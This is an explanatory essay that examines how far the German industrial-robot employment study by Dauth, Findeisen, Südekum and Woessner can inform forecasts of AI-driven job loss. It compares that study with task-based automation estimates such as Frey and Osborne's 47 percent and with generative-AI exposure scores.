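# What Jens Südekum's robot evidence implies for forecasts of AI-driven job loss

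## What the study of German robots measured and found

Economists have long disagreed about whether machines that do people's work reduce the total number of jobs or only change which jobs exist, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a study of industrial robots in Germany by Jens Südekum and his coauthors. They found fewer manufacturing jobs after two decades of automation, but no measurable fall in total employment. How much should that result count against forecasts that AI will put large numbers of people out of work?

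Jens Südekum, who wrote the study with Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and Nicole Woessner, has publicly cited it to argue against predictions of mass unemployment. He is professor of international economics at DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf. He also advises Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, as personal representative for macroeconomic development, an honorary post outside the ministry, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. The study appeared in three versions that differ in important ways: *German Robots* (2017), *Adjusting to Robots* (2018) and *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), the last in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*.

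An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A machine operator in a car plant, for example, loads parts, watches the line, checks welds and clears faults. Displacement is the loss of work that occurs when machines take over people's tasks. The operator may still keep the job, since the employer can assign other tasks. The gross effect of a technology is the number of jobs that disappear in the sector that adopts it. The net effect also includes the jobs that appear elsewhere, for instance because a more productive factory buys more cleaning, security and IT services from local firms. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk of automation is neither a gross nor a net effect, because it concerns what machines could do. The German study measured employment after the machines had arrived.

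### From robot counts to exposed counties

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) surveys robot suppliers every year. Its figures cover about 90 percent of the world market by country and industry, but there is no count of the robots in each German county. A robot in these figures is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that can do several manual jobs, such as welding, painting or packing, so conveyor belts and office software are excluded.

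Dauth and colleagues joined the IFR counts to German social security records, which hold the job histories of employees other than civil servants. The records gave them the number of people working in each industry in each of 402 counties in 1994, and employment there in 2014. They then predicted each county's robot exposure from the industries it started with:

exposure of a county = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the county's workers in 1994) × (robots the industry added across Germany from 1994 to 2014, per thousand of its workers in 1994)

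If a tenth of a county's workers made cars in 1994, carmaking alone gives it an exposure of at least 10, because the German industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers over the next twenty years. The average county's exposure was 4.6, but a few extreme cases pull the average up, and the middle half of counties lay between 1.4 and 4.5. Exposure in Wolfsburg, Ingolstadt and Dingolfing-Landau, where Volkswagen, Audi and BMW build cars, was far higher than in all other counties.

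Südekum and his coauthors then compared counties, estimating how employment growth between 1994 and 2014 varied with exposure to robots. They controlled for the age, sex, nationality and education of the workforce and for the county's mix of nine broad industry groups. They also controlled for two other shocks of the period, trade with China and Eastern Europe and investment in computers and communications equipment.

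This kind of comparison can still mislead. If demand for German cars boomed, carmakers would buy robots and hire people at the same time, and the robots would look harmless. Dauth and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside measure that predicts robot adoption but should not affect German jobs in any other way. They chose robot adoption in the same industries in Spain, France, Italy, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The estimate uses only the part of German adoption that follows the foreign pattern, which they assumed reflects robots becoming more usable in some kinds of production than in others. A shock that hit carmakers all over Europe would still affect the estimate. To test for this, in 2018 they dropped the four euro-area countries and got very similar results. That is some reassurance, though Sweden and Britain also share many shocks with Germany.

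### Jobs lost in factories, jobs gained in services

Dauth and colleagues' preferred estimates from 2021 give the change in employment over twenty years for each additional robot per thousand workers. The second set of standard errors is stricter because it takes into account that counties with similar industries tend to suffer similar shocks. The last column comes from a separate estimate that uses jobs as a share of population.

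| Employment | Change, 1994–2014 | Conventional standard error | Stricter standard error | Jobs per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +0.07% | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.3 |
| Manufacturing | −0.47% | 0.16 | 0.29 | −1.7 |
| Outside manufacturing | +0.72% | 0.33 | 0.46 | +2.0 |

This means that manufacturing grew about 1.4 percentage points less over the two decades in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th percentile.

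With conventional standard errors, both the manufacturing loss and the gain elsewhere are statistically significant. With the stricter ones, each estimate is about 1.6 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of roughly two. The net effect is also less certain than the word "zero" suggests. With the stricter errors, the 95 percent interval for total employment runs from a loss of about 1.9 jobs per robot to a gain of about 2.5, and the conventional errors make it wider still. Dauth and colleagues found no evidence of a net loss, but they conceded in 2017 that they could not decisively rule out an effect.

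The best-known number, a loss of 275,000 manufacturing jobs, also dates from the 2017 version. In that version, one more robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing jobs as a share of the population by 0.0595 percentage points. Jobs in the data amounted to about 28 percent of the population, so there were about 3,556 residents per thousand workers, and 0.0595 percent of 3,556 is 2.12 jobs per robot. Germany added 130,428 robots between 1994 and 2014. Multiplying that by 2.12 gives 276,507 jobs, which the authors round to 275,000. This is about 23 percent of the overall decline of 1.2 million manufacturing jobs. They left the total out of the 2021 version, whose lower estimate of 1.7 jobs per robot would bring it to about 222,000.

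Nearly nine tenths of the offsetting gain came in business services, the firms that sell IT, cleaning or security to other firms. The gain also depended heavily on robots in carmaking. When Dauth and colleagues separated carmaking from other industries, both groups of robots were associated with similar job losses in manufacturing, but the gain outside manufacturing was 0.71 percent for robots in car plants and an imprecisely estimated 0.07 percent for robots elsewhere. They interpret this as a sign that productivity gains were especially large in carmaking, and point out that such gains should grow with the size of the market. Germany is a large exporter of cars. If they are right, whether automation adds service jobs depends on whether the industry can sell much more once its costs fall.

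The effect of robots also changed over the twenty years. In 2017 Dauth and colleagues split the period in two and found no notable harm from 1994 to 2004 but significant losses in total employment from 2004 to 2014, even though robot exposure grew more in the first decade. The 2021 version contains a related check that stops in 2007, before the financial crisis. Its estimated manufacturing loss is only 0.13 percent, well within the margin of error. Both results suggest that most of the damage came late, which makes the twenty-year average less reassuring.

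### Who bore the loss

Because the records follow individuals, Dauth and colleagues could divide the manufacturing loss of 0.47 percent among groups of workers. In heavily exposed counties, people who already held manufacturing jobs in 1994 were more likely to be at the same plant in 2014, which added 0.17 percent to manufacturing employment, but less likely to be at a different manufacturing plant, which subtracted 0.25 percent. Another 0.25 percent, slightly more than half of the total loss, was jobs that people entering the labour market after 1994 did not get. Most of the remainder reflects fewer hires of people who had been out of work or in other sectors.

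As far as the estimates show, the entrants still found work. The same calculation for services gives a gain of 0.57 percent from people who entered the labour market after 1994, so the typical young person in an exposed county started a career in a different sector. Among workers up to the age of 30, the share with a university degree also rose faster in exposed counties, and the share with an apprenticeship fell.

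About three quarters of the extra retention among incumbent workers came from people moving to a different occupation at the same plant. Their new occupations involved more abstract and fewer routine tasks. A second analysis, which followed 720,562 manufacturing workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994, also found higher retention. Over twenty years, workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot adoption spent 171 more days at their original plant than those in an industry at the 25th percentile. The effect on total days in work was small and statistically unclear.

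### What changed between 2017 and 2021

All three versions report the same broad pattern of fewer factory jobs, more service jobs and stable employment for incumbent workers. The authors changed their emphasis on how this harmed those workers.

In 2017 Dauth and colleagues described workers as having accepted lower wages in exchange for job security. Over twenty years, a worker at the 75th percentile of robot exposure lost only 1,266 euros more than one at the 25th, but a worker at the 90th percentile lost almost 16,000 euros more than one at the 10th. The losses fell mainly on medium-skilled workers, who had completed an apprenticeship and made up about three quarters of the sample, and most of all on machine operators. The 2017 version also concluded that robots had helped reduce the labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, because productivity rose in exposed counties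 while average wages did not. The 2018 version kept the findings on wages and the labour share, and estimated the effect on the labour share directly. By its estimate, the labour share fell 1.32 percentage points more between 2004 and 2014 in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

By 2021, Dauth and colleagues stressed in the abstract that incumbent workers' new jobs were of higher quality than their old ones and that young people were choosing university over vocational training. They rated each occupation's quality by its median pay in 1994, its share of graduates and its mix of tasks, so a worker who moved into a better-paid occupation counts as upgraded regardless of what that worker then earned.

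The 2021 version makes more cautious claims about pay than its abstract or the earlier versions suggest. Average wages in exposed counties show no clear change, with a small fall in manufacturing and a small rise in other sectors. The paper concludes that robots hardly affected individual workers' average earnings. Machine operators are the main exception. Over twenty years, those at the 75th percentile of exposure lost about 41 percent of one year's starting pay relative to those at the 25th. Managers, engineers and scientists show small gains that are not statistically significant.

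The 2017 estimate of the average earnings loss roughly halved, and its standard error roughly quadrupled, after the authors replaced their 72 industries with the 25 for which the IFR publishes robot counts. The loss, which had looked modest but firm, became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The 2021 paper also reports that workers who stayed at their plants gained, partly through higher wages, while those forced to leave lost. The underlying figures divide earnings by where workers earned them, and exposed workers stayed longer at their original plant, by 8.4 days for each additional robot per thousand workers. At starting pay, 8.4 days are worth 2.3 percent of a year's earnings. The estimated gain in earnings at the original plant is 2.1 percent, so longer stays alone could account for all of it.

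The main text of the 2021 version gives no estimate for the labour share. The claim that robots moved income from German workers to owners therefore rests on the two working papers. The final text neither repeats nor retracts that claim.

### From counties to a country, and from Germany to the United States

The method compares counties with one another, so it misses anything that robots did to all of them equally, such as making cars cheaper for every German household or reducing orders for suppliers across the country. Calculating a national total requires assuming that the differences between counties add up to the effect on Germany. Dauth and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018 when they presented their own total of 276,507. Their estimate was 10 to 15 percent lower when they used a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that lets the effects dampen across the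 economy.

The assumption is shakier for the gains than for the losses. Almost 30% of the estimated service growth in the 2021 version consists of people who had worked in a different region in 1994. They add to employment in their new county, but not in Germany as a whole unless somebody else filled the jobs they left. The earlier versions found no effect of robots on population, which limits the size of this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

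Using data on individual plants from 2014 to 2018, Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023) found in *Robot Adoption at German Plants* that robot use was rare, very unevenly spread and concentrated in exceptional plants. Their earlier working paper (2020) put the share of German plants with robots in 2018 at 1.55 percent. Such uneven adoption fits poorly with the county measure, which assigns every region the same number of new robots per worker in a given industry. Two counties with equal numbers of plastics workers count as equally exposed even if all the robots are in one of them. The concentration does make it easier to understand why plants kept their existing workers, since a large plant has more places to move people to. But Deng and colleagues studied which plants adopt robots, not what happened to jobs afterwards, so their work does not test the offset in services.

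Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose method the German study copied, found that each additional robot in the United States eliminated three to six jobs in total, as Dauth and colleagues report from a 2017 working paper. Fewer robots cannot explain Germany's better result, because in 2014 it had 7.6 per thousand workers and the United States had 1.6. According to Dauth and colleagues, displacement in Germany was about half the American size, and the larger difference was outside the factories, where Germany gained service jobs and the United States saw only weak offsetting forces. Studies of the same type of machine, using much the same method, thus found different effects on net employment in two rich countries. That is reason enough not to treat the German finding of no net effect as a general law of automation.

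Dauth and colleagues propose German labour institutions as the main explanation for the job security. Unions bargain over pay for much of manufacturing, and works councils, which represent employees inside a firm, have a say in how it reorganises. In 2017 the researchers suggested that both had accepted lower wages in return for keeping people on, as German unions had done earlier when employers threatened to move production to Eastern Europe. This conjecture fitted the pattern of stable jobs and falling pay, but it lost some support when the average pay loss became uncertain.

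Dauth and colleagues ran a more direct test in the 2021 version, dividing the counties by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993. The tendency of incumbents to stay at their plants was twice as strong where unions were strong, and the manufacturing loss was about a third as large, 0.26 percent against 0.75. They caution that the two groups of counties may differ in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the gap in losses could be due to chance. They nevertheless conclude that protecting incumbents shifted the burden onto the young. The comparison gives this conclusion little support, because the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs for new entrants was 0.13 percent in the strongly unionised counties and 0.42 percent in the others. These figures are imprecise too, but if anything they suggest that entrants also fared better where unions were strong.

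## Forecasts built from the tasks in each occupation

Unlike the German robot study, the best-known forecasts of mass job loss start from descriptions of what people in each occupation do. Researchers judge how much of that work machines could take over, which is the occupation's technical potential. This measure does not depend on whether any employer buys the machines. Südekum's criticism of the forecasts is mostly about the difference between technical potential and what employers actually adopt.

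### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in each occupation and the abilities they require. The paper's final dataset covered 702 occupations with 138 million jobs, or about 97 percent of US employment in 2010.

Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they then labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks of the job, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included cashiers, paralegals and insurance underwriters, and the 33 labelled 0 included surgeons, clergy and lawyers.

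To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET ratings of abilities and working conditions that they expected to be difficult for machines. Three concern perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern social intelligence (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They fitted a statistical model of how the labels varied with these ratings across the 70 labelled occupations, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. Some of these probabilities contradicted the labels people had assigned. Waiters were labelled 0 but came out at 0.94, while surveyors were labelled 1 but came out at 0.38.

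Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times with different halves. It scored 0.89 on average, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the test could not show whether they were correct, because it compared the model's predictions only with the labellers' own judgements.

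In the last step, Frey and Osborne classed every occupation with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk and added up the people working in those occupations, who made up 47 percent of US employment. Südekum (2018), in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, rightly calls the threshold arbitrary. He also mistakenly describes the result as 47 percent of all occupations, but the error is harmless because about 45 percent of the occupations in Frey and Osborne's appendix are above the threshold.

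Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Two decades from 2013 is 2033. They said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, because that would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance.

Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne go further. They suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, and they expect computers to replace most workers in transport, logistics and office support in a first wave. In *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, a report for the German labour ministry, Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) objected that by speaking of jobs "at risk", Frey and Osborne had in effect equated what machines could do with what would happen. Frey and Osborne can fairly say that journalists ignored their caveats,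 but their paper encouraged the misreading.

### Three answers for Germany from one set of scores

Other researchers soon applied the American probabilities to Germany, and their estimates of the share of jobs at risk ranged from 12 to 59 percent. In *Die Roboter kommen* (2015), ING-DiBa economists Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk concluded that technology threatened 18.3 million of the 30.9 million jobs they covered, or 59 percent. A press release from ING-DiBa (2015) gave a time frame of ten to 20 years.

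Brzeski and Burk's 59 percent is higher than Frey and Osborne's 47 percent partly because they counted differently. Frey and Osborne's figure is the share of jobs in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. Brzeski and Burk multiplied the number of jobs in each occupation by its probability and added up the results, so their figure is an average probability across all the jobs covered. For example, they counted 650,000 of the 1.18 million jobs for bus, lorry and other drivers as threatened, because the probability for that group was 55 percent. With a cut-off at 0.7, none of those jobs would count. Bonin and colleagues, who kept the cut-off, got 42 percent for Germany in the same month.

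Bonin and colleagues then analyzed individual workers instead of occupations, and the German figure fell to 12 percent. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) extended this approach to 21 countries in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, using an international survey of adult skills in which workers report what they do in their own jobs. For the American respondents, they estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities varied with the reported tasks and with other characteristics of the worker and the job. They then used that relationship to predict a probability for each worker in every country, and counted the workers at 70 percent or more.

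| Estimate | Country | Unit rated | What is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | United States | Occupation | Jobs above the cut-off | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues | United States | Individual worker | Jobs above the cut-off | 9% |
| ING-DiBa | Germany | Occupation | Average probability | 59% |
| Bonin and colleagues | Germany | Occupation | Jobs above the cut-off | 42% |
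| Arntz and colleagues | Germany | Individual worker | Jobs above the cut-off | 12% |

The case for rating individual workers is that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 percent probability of automation. But according to Arntz and colleagues, only 24 percent of these clerks do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne put at 92 percent, the share is 4 percent. If machines cannot handle contact with colleagues and customers, few of these jobs can be fully automated.

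This is a good criticism of the 47 percent estimate, but it doesn't establish that the true figure is 9 percent. Arntz and colleagues made no new judgement of what machines can do, and all five estimates in the table are based on the same 70 labels. Their model also includes workers' gender, education and income, so two people who do identical tasks can receive different probabilities. Some of the drop may also be statistical. Predictions from such a model are usually less spread out than the scores used to fit it, because the survey answers explain only part of the variation. Fewer workers then reach the 70 percent cut-off, even if the average probability has hardly changed.

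### What machines could do and what pays

Südekum considers the choice between 9 and 47 percent secondary. He argues that all such studies estimate whether machines could perform tasks that people now do, which leaves open whether firms will use them to do so. Firms choose the technology that brings them the most profit in the long run, given current and expected wages and prices. Many jobs that machines could do will stay with people because automating them would not be profitable.

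Südekum's example is the cook, whom Frey and Osborne rated 96 percent automatable. Prototype robots can prepare sophisticated meals without help, yet in 2018 practically no restaurant or canteen used one, and Südekum saw no sign that the number of cooks was falling. Brzeski and Burk had conceded in 2015 that cooking robots were still too expensive for wide use.

The example needs two corrections. *The Future of Employment* gives the 0.96 to restaurant cooks, and gives chefs and head cooks 0.10. The figure is also the probability that the whole occupation is automatable, whereas Südekum takes it to mean that machines could do practically all of a cook's tasks. Neither correction supports a forecast of mass layoffs in kitchens.

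A more serious difficulty is that the price of robots can fall. Frey and Osborne expected wages to rise relative to the cost of equipment in the long run, which would make automation steadily more profitable. If so, the cook's job is safe only for the time being. Südekum anticipates this objection and answers that cheaper machines also create demand for labour, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. On its own, the cook example shows that a job can be technically possible to automate for years without being automated.

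Südekum's statistical evidence comes from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. In *Substitution potential of occupations*, Dengler and Matthes (2018) estimated how much of each German occupation's work computers or computer-controlled machines could already do. The share of employees in occupations where machines could do more than 70 percent of the work rose from 15 percent in 2013 to 25 percent in 2016. According to Südekum, Dengler and Matthes found no evidence that employment had fared worse in the more threatened occupations over those three years.

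Three years of an expanding labour market are a short test, particularly as much of the potential had only just appeared. A chart in IAB's *Betroffenheit der sozialversicherungspflichtig Beschäftigten vom Substituierbarkeitspotenzial der Berufe* (2021) shows that 34 percent of the employees covered were in high-potential occupations in 2019. Their number had grown from 4.4 million to 11.3 million in six years, while total covered employment rose from 29.4 million to 33.5 million. Most of the 6.9 million additional people cannot have been new hires. They were largely in jobs that moved into the high category as technology improved, and Dengler (2019), in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen und Veränderbarkeit von Berufsbildern*, explains that occupations had changed more slowly than the possible uses of machines. Since the potential more than doubled while employment grew, it is clearly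 a poor guide to the number of jobs over such a period.

A task-based forecast may still be a guide to which jobs grow. ING Deutschland, the bank behind the 59 percent figure, looked back at it five years later in *Beschäftigung auf Rekordniveau versteckt Folgen von Strukturwandel, Digitalisierung und Automatisierung* (2020). The bank acknowledged that record employment made the job-loss scenarios look like scaremongering, but pointed to larger shifts between occupations hidden by the overall figure.

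### How the ranking held up

Longer tests support that distinction. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in the OECD paper *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?*, followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Their risk scores came from an earlier OECD study that built on Frey and Osborne's hand labels. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the high-risk occupations and by about 18 percent in the low-risk ones. The ranking thus had some predictive value, but even the high-risk occupations gained jobs on average. Countries with more high-risk jobs in 2012 also did not have weaker employment growth afterwards.

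Low-risk occupations tend to need more education, and occupations that need more education had been growing faster for decades, so new technology may not be the cause of the gap. In *Growth Trends for Selected Occupations Considered at Risk from Automation*, written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel (2022) compared recent employment with earlier trends in occupations that commentators often name as threatened. He found little support for a general acceleration of job losses.

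Frey and Osborne defended themselves in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2018), an article for the Oxford Martin School, writing that they had examined how susceptible existing jobs were to new technology and had not predicted an employment apocalypse. On this reading, the OECD and US results do not refute them, since jobs can be highly susceptible to a technology that is adopted slowly. But employment figures can then hardly ever prove the 47 percent estimate wrong, which makes it much less useful as a forecast.

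In 2013, Frey and Osborne made an important mistake about the order in which machines would acquire new abilities. They expected dexterity and perception to improve first, allowing repair and maintenance work to be automated, and creative and social intelligence to come last. They pointed out that no chat program had yet convinced the judges of an annual competition that it was human. Generative AI systems now produce text, code, images and other content, and increasingly carry out whole pieces of office work. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), Frey and Osborne accepted that these systems had widened the range of tasks open to automation, including creative work and social contact on a screen. They still thought that dealing with people in person would remain hard to replace. They also expected the technology to let less experienced people do work that had been reserved for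 specialists, so specialists might face more competition and lower pay even where their jobs survived.

### Exposure to generative AI

Most researchers who rate occupations for generative AI now publish exposure scores, which rate how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, and avoid predicting automation. Many of them followed *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team mostly from OpenAI. Eloundou's team counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. People familiar with the models rated the tasks, and so did GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

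Eloundou and colleagues distinguished tasks that a language model could speed up directly from tasks for which somebody would first have to build additional software, such as a program that connects the model to a company's records. How much the second group should count is a matter of choice, so they calculated three versions of the score:

- direct exposure only: the share of tasks that the model speeds up by itself
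- the middle version: that share plus half the share that needs added software
- full exposure: both shares added together

Suppose an occupation consists of ten equally weighted tasks. A language model can speed up four of them directly, two more with added software, and the other four not at all. The score is 0.4 on the first version, 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 on the second, and 0.6 on the third. The scores differ only because each version gives a different weight to the two tasks that need added software.

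These numbers measure neither the probability of losing the job nor the working time saved. If each task takes a tenth of the week and AI exactly halves the time for the four directly exposed tasks, it frees 20 percent of the week. If it halves the time for all six, it frees 30 percent. The employer might use that time to increase output, assign other tasks or cut staff, and the score is the same in each case.

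Using this method, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. These estimates are now out of date, because the raters were told to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time, and AI systems can now take in far more. The human raters also knew the models better than they knew most of the occupations.

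The change in the ranking of occupations has lasted better than the totals. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave lawyers a probability of 0.035, writers 0.038, developers of application software 0.042, mathematicians 0.047 and public relations specialists 0.18. Ten years later the human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* placed writers, public relations specialists and translators among the most exposed occupations, and mathematicians received the maximum score on the broadest measure. Exposure was generally higher in better-paid jobs, whereas Frey and Osborne had found the opposite. Clerical workers, though, are near the top of both lists. General office clerks had a probability of 0.96 in 2013, so the newer scores mostly add educated professionals to a group that forecasters had long considered vulnerable.

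The International Labour Organization found a similar pattern across countries. In its *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the world's workers, and about a third of those in rich countries, were in occupations with some exposure. Only 3.3 percent were in the highest category, which requires a high average score and little variation between tasks, because a job with a few tasks that AI cannot do still needs a person. Clerical occupations were the most exposed, and exposure had risen in media, software and finance occupations since the previous edition. In Germany, too, substitution potential rose most between 2019 and 2022 in occupations that usually require a university degree, although that measure covers all computer technology, not only generative AI.

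### What the robot result can refute

A forecast of mass unemployment depends on two claims, that machines can do a large share of the work and that the resulting displacement will reduce the total number of jobs. Exposure scores and their predecessors concern the first claim. The robot study provides evidence on the second. Robots reduced the number of factory jobs in Germany, but total employment showed no measurable fall.

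This evidence is enough to reject any simple conversion of exposed jobs into lost jobs, including the headlines that took 47 percent of employment being at high risk to mean that half of all jobs would disappear. But it gives no reason to lower the 47 percent estimate or any occupation's score. We can't learn how well a language model drafts contracts from the effect of a welding robot on a car plant. Checking whether the scores for lawyers are too high requires testing AI on legal work.

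## How Südekum carries the robot result over to AI

The robot study covers the years up to 2014 and looks at machines that weld, paint and pack. Südekum has nonetheless drawn on it, along with a general economic argument about what happens after machines take over tasks, to make forecasts about AI. He made the fullest of these forecasts in 2018 and 2019, several years before generative AI came into wide use.

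### His statements since 2018

Südekum (2018) already set out the core of the position in *Digitalisierung und demografischer Wandel*, the slides for a talk in May 2018. He asked what would happen if technology affected the labour market more strongly than population ageing did, and answered that wages would fall but there would be no mass unemployment.

In August 2018 Südekum applied the robot findings to AI. He wrote that self-learning algorithms would affect different sectors and occupations than robots had, such as those in services, but that he did not expect fundamentally different effects. Wage losses could be larger, though nobody could reliably predict whether they would be. He acknowledged that robots are only one part of digitalisation, but argued that because they can be measured, the study also offers insight into other technologies. That holds only if other technologies work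 in a similar way, and his reasons for thinking they do come mostly from economic theory.

By 2019 Südekum was arguing in public with the philosopher Richard David Precht, who predicted unemployment on a scale the Federal Republic had never seen. In *Digitalisierung und Arbeitsmärkte im Wettbewerb der Systeme*, a talk to the electrical industry's annual congress, Südekum (2019) quoted Precht alongside his own reply from a newspaper: "Please never say again that digitalisation creates mass unemployment."

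In the talk, Südekum used the robot study to describe the past, but for the future he relied on a World Economic Forum survey of 313 companies with 15 million employees. From it, the Forum extrapolated in 2018 that 75 million jobs would disappear and 133 million new ones would appear. The survey is much weaker evidence than the robot study, because the companies reported their plans and expectations, and nobody compared firms or regions that adopted the technology with others that did not. According to the business website Xpert.Digital, the Forum later forecast a net loss of 14 million jobs for 2023 to 2027, then a net gain of 78 million for 2025 to 2030. These later forecasts included causes other than technology, such as rising living costs, so they do not refute the 2018 figure, but they show how unstable such expectations are.

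Südekum repeated his view after ChatGPT appeared. TH Wildau's course handout *Künstliche Intelligenz* reproduces a 30 April 2023 report by the news programme Tagesschau on his interview with the broadcaster SWR. He saw no threat of mass unemployment from the spread of AI, but he expected changes because AI has many uses and technology can replace the typical tasks of some occupations fairly well.

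Südekum does not appear to have returned to the question in public between 2024 and 2026, although AI improved greatly in those years. As an adviser to the finance minister, he has spoken mainly about a shortage of workers. In osna.fm's *German Economic Reforms Aim to Double Growth Potential, Economist Says*, he says the shrinking working population is the main constraint on German growth and wants new technologies to raise productivity. That fits his earlier position, but he does not forecast there how AI will affect jobs.

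### Whether cheaper output saves the jobs

Südekum begins his economic argument by observing that machines take over tasks, and rarely whole occupations. His example is a gardener who gets a robot to mow the lawn. The gardener then has more time for growing flowers and designing gardens, which are harder to automate, and does them better. Aarhus University's *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages*, which covers AI in Danish workplaces, partly supports him. It reports that AI mainly changes the mix of tasks within exposed jobs, whereas robots replaced jobs and created new ones.

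Südekum added that the fewer routine tasks an occupation has, the more its workers benefit from machines. This claim no longer holds up well, because generative AI can draft contracts, write programs and plan gardens, none of which is routine in his sense.

Südekum conceded that even if every gardener keeps some tasks, a firm with five gardeners may now need only four. He wrote that whether overall demand for labour falls depends largely on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

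Suppose AI lets each employee of an accounting firm do 25 percent more work. If labour is the firm's only cost and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, its price falls to 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of its old level. If demand has a constant price elasticity e, customers buy 1.25^e times as much. Since each employee produces 1.25 times as much, the firm needs 1.25^e / 1.25 = 1.25^(e − 1) times its old staff.

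| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

Südekum's example of elastic demand is Amazon, which increased its warehouse robots from 1,400 to 45,000 between 2014 and 2017 while tripling its staff. He attributes the hiring to lower prices and the extra demand they brought. But a retailer can also grow by taking customers from other shops, and the jobs lost there do not appear in its own figures. The robot study is better evidence on this point. It found a clear gain in service jobs only for robots in carmaking, an industry that sells worldwide.

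Südekum wrote that he knew of no evidence that people's material needs were so fully met that demand no longer responded to prices. That is probably right for goods as a whole, but AI affects particular services, and demand for some responds to price more than demand for others. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, however little they cost. Demand for custom software could grow if it became cheaper, since many small companies have never been able to afford any.

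Inelastic demand in one industry also doesn't have to reduce employment in the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, the accounting firm's customers spend 11 percent less on accounting and can spend that money on something else. If whatever they buy takes as much human work per euro, it supports as many jobs as accounting has lost. This is a good reason not to treat the total losses in exposed occupations as unemployment. But the new spending supports fewer jobs if the businesses that receive it are also replacing people with AI.

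The calculation also assumes that customers get the whole saving. If the firm passes on only half, its price falls by 10 percent and employment drops by about 6 percent, even with an elasticity of 1.5. Südekum reported in 2018 that robots had raised productivity and profits but not average wages. Owners spend and invest their profits, so the money still creates demand, though not necessarily for things that take much human work.

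### How much the shrinking workforce can absorb

Südekum argues that Germany's ageing population works against displacement because employers will have fewer people to hire anyway. The projection he used in 2018 shows the labour force falling from about 45 million to under 40 million by 2060. The Bundesbank also says demographic change reduces the supply of labour and weighs on growth. But Südekum described digitalisation and demography as competing forces and said nobody could foresee which would be stronger.

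A fall of five million in the labour force over 42 years averages about 120,000 people a year, or 0.3 percent of the labour force, and more than that while the baby boomers retire. The 275,000 factory jobs that Südekum attributed to robots come to only about 14,000 a year. But if AI displaced one percent of the labour force every year, the average demographic decline would offset only about a quarter of those losses.

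The vacancies must also suit the people who lose work. An office clerk cannot take over from a retiring nurse or electrician without years of training. The Next Web (2026) reports that Germans tend to present AI as filling jobs nobody applies for, and rightly calls this view unproven.

### Lower wages instead of unemployment

Südekum also considered the worst case, in which demand for labour falls faster than supply. Even then he expected wages to fall, as prices do when demand drops, but no mass unemployment. Lower wages would make people more attractive to employers relative to machines, which would limit job losses.

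The robot study provides little support for Südekum's claim about wages. Total employment in Germany held up because service jobs replaced factory jobs, so the study could not show how wages would respond to a general fall in demand for labour. In 2018 Südekum could point to skilled workers who had apparently kept their jobs but lost pay. After the 2021 version of the study found no clear effect on average earnings, that example was largely limited to machine operators. His claim is therefore largely theoretical.

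Wages cannot fall without limit, because Germany has a statutory minimum wage and collective agreements set higher floors in many industries. If a person's work is worth less to employers than the floor, they will not hire that person, who then stays unemployed. How often this happens depends on where displaced people look for work. An experienced programmer can take a large pay cut and still earn far more than the minimum, whereas a clerk who applies for a job in a shop may already be close to it. Südekum also expected wages to adjust only over the medium to long term, so unemployment could be high for years before they do.

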